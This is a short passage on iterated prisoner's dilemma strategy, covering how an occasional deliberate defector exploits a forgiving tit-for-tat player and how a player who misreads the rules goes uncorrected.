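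Au and Nau point out that a hypocrite could exploit this tolerance by usually playing tit-for-tat and occasionally defecting on purpose. If she defects once every five rounds and her partner always forgives her, she averages 3.4 points a round and her partner 2.4, assuming no accidents. Like the saboteur who picks B 45% of the time, she stays within what the observer excuses.

The strategy also relies on accidents being brief. A player who has misread the rules and thinks that defecting helps her partner will defect every time, so the strategy will soon treat her as having changed her policy. It will probably start defecting too, which protects its score but does not correct her misunderstanding, and the game gives the players no way to discuss it.
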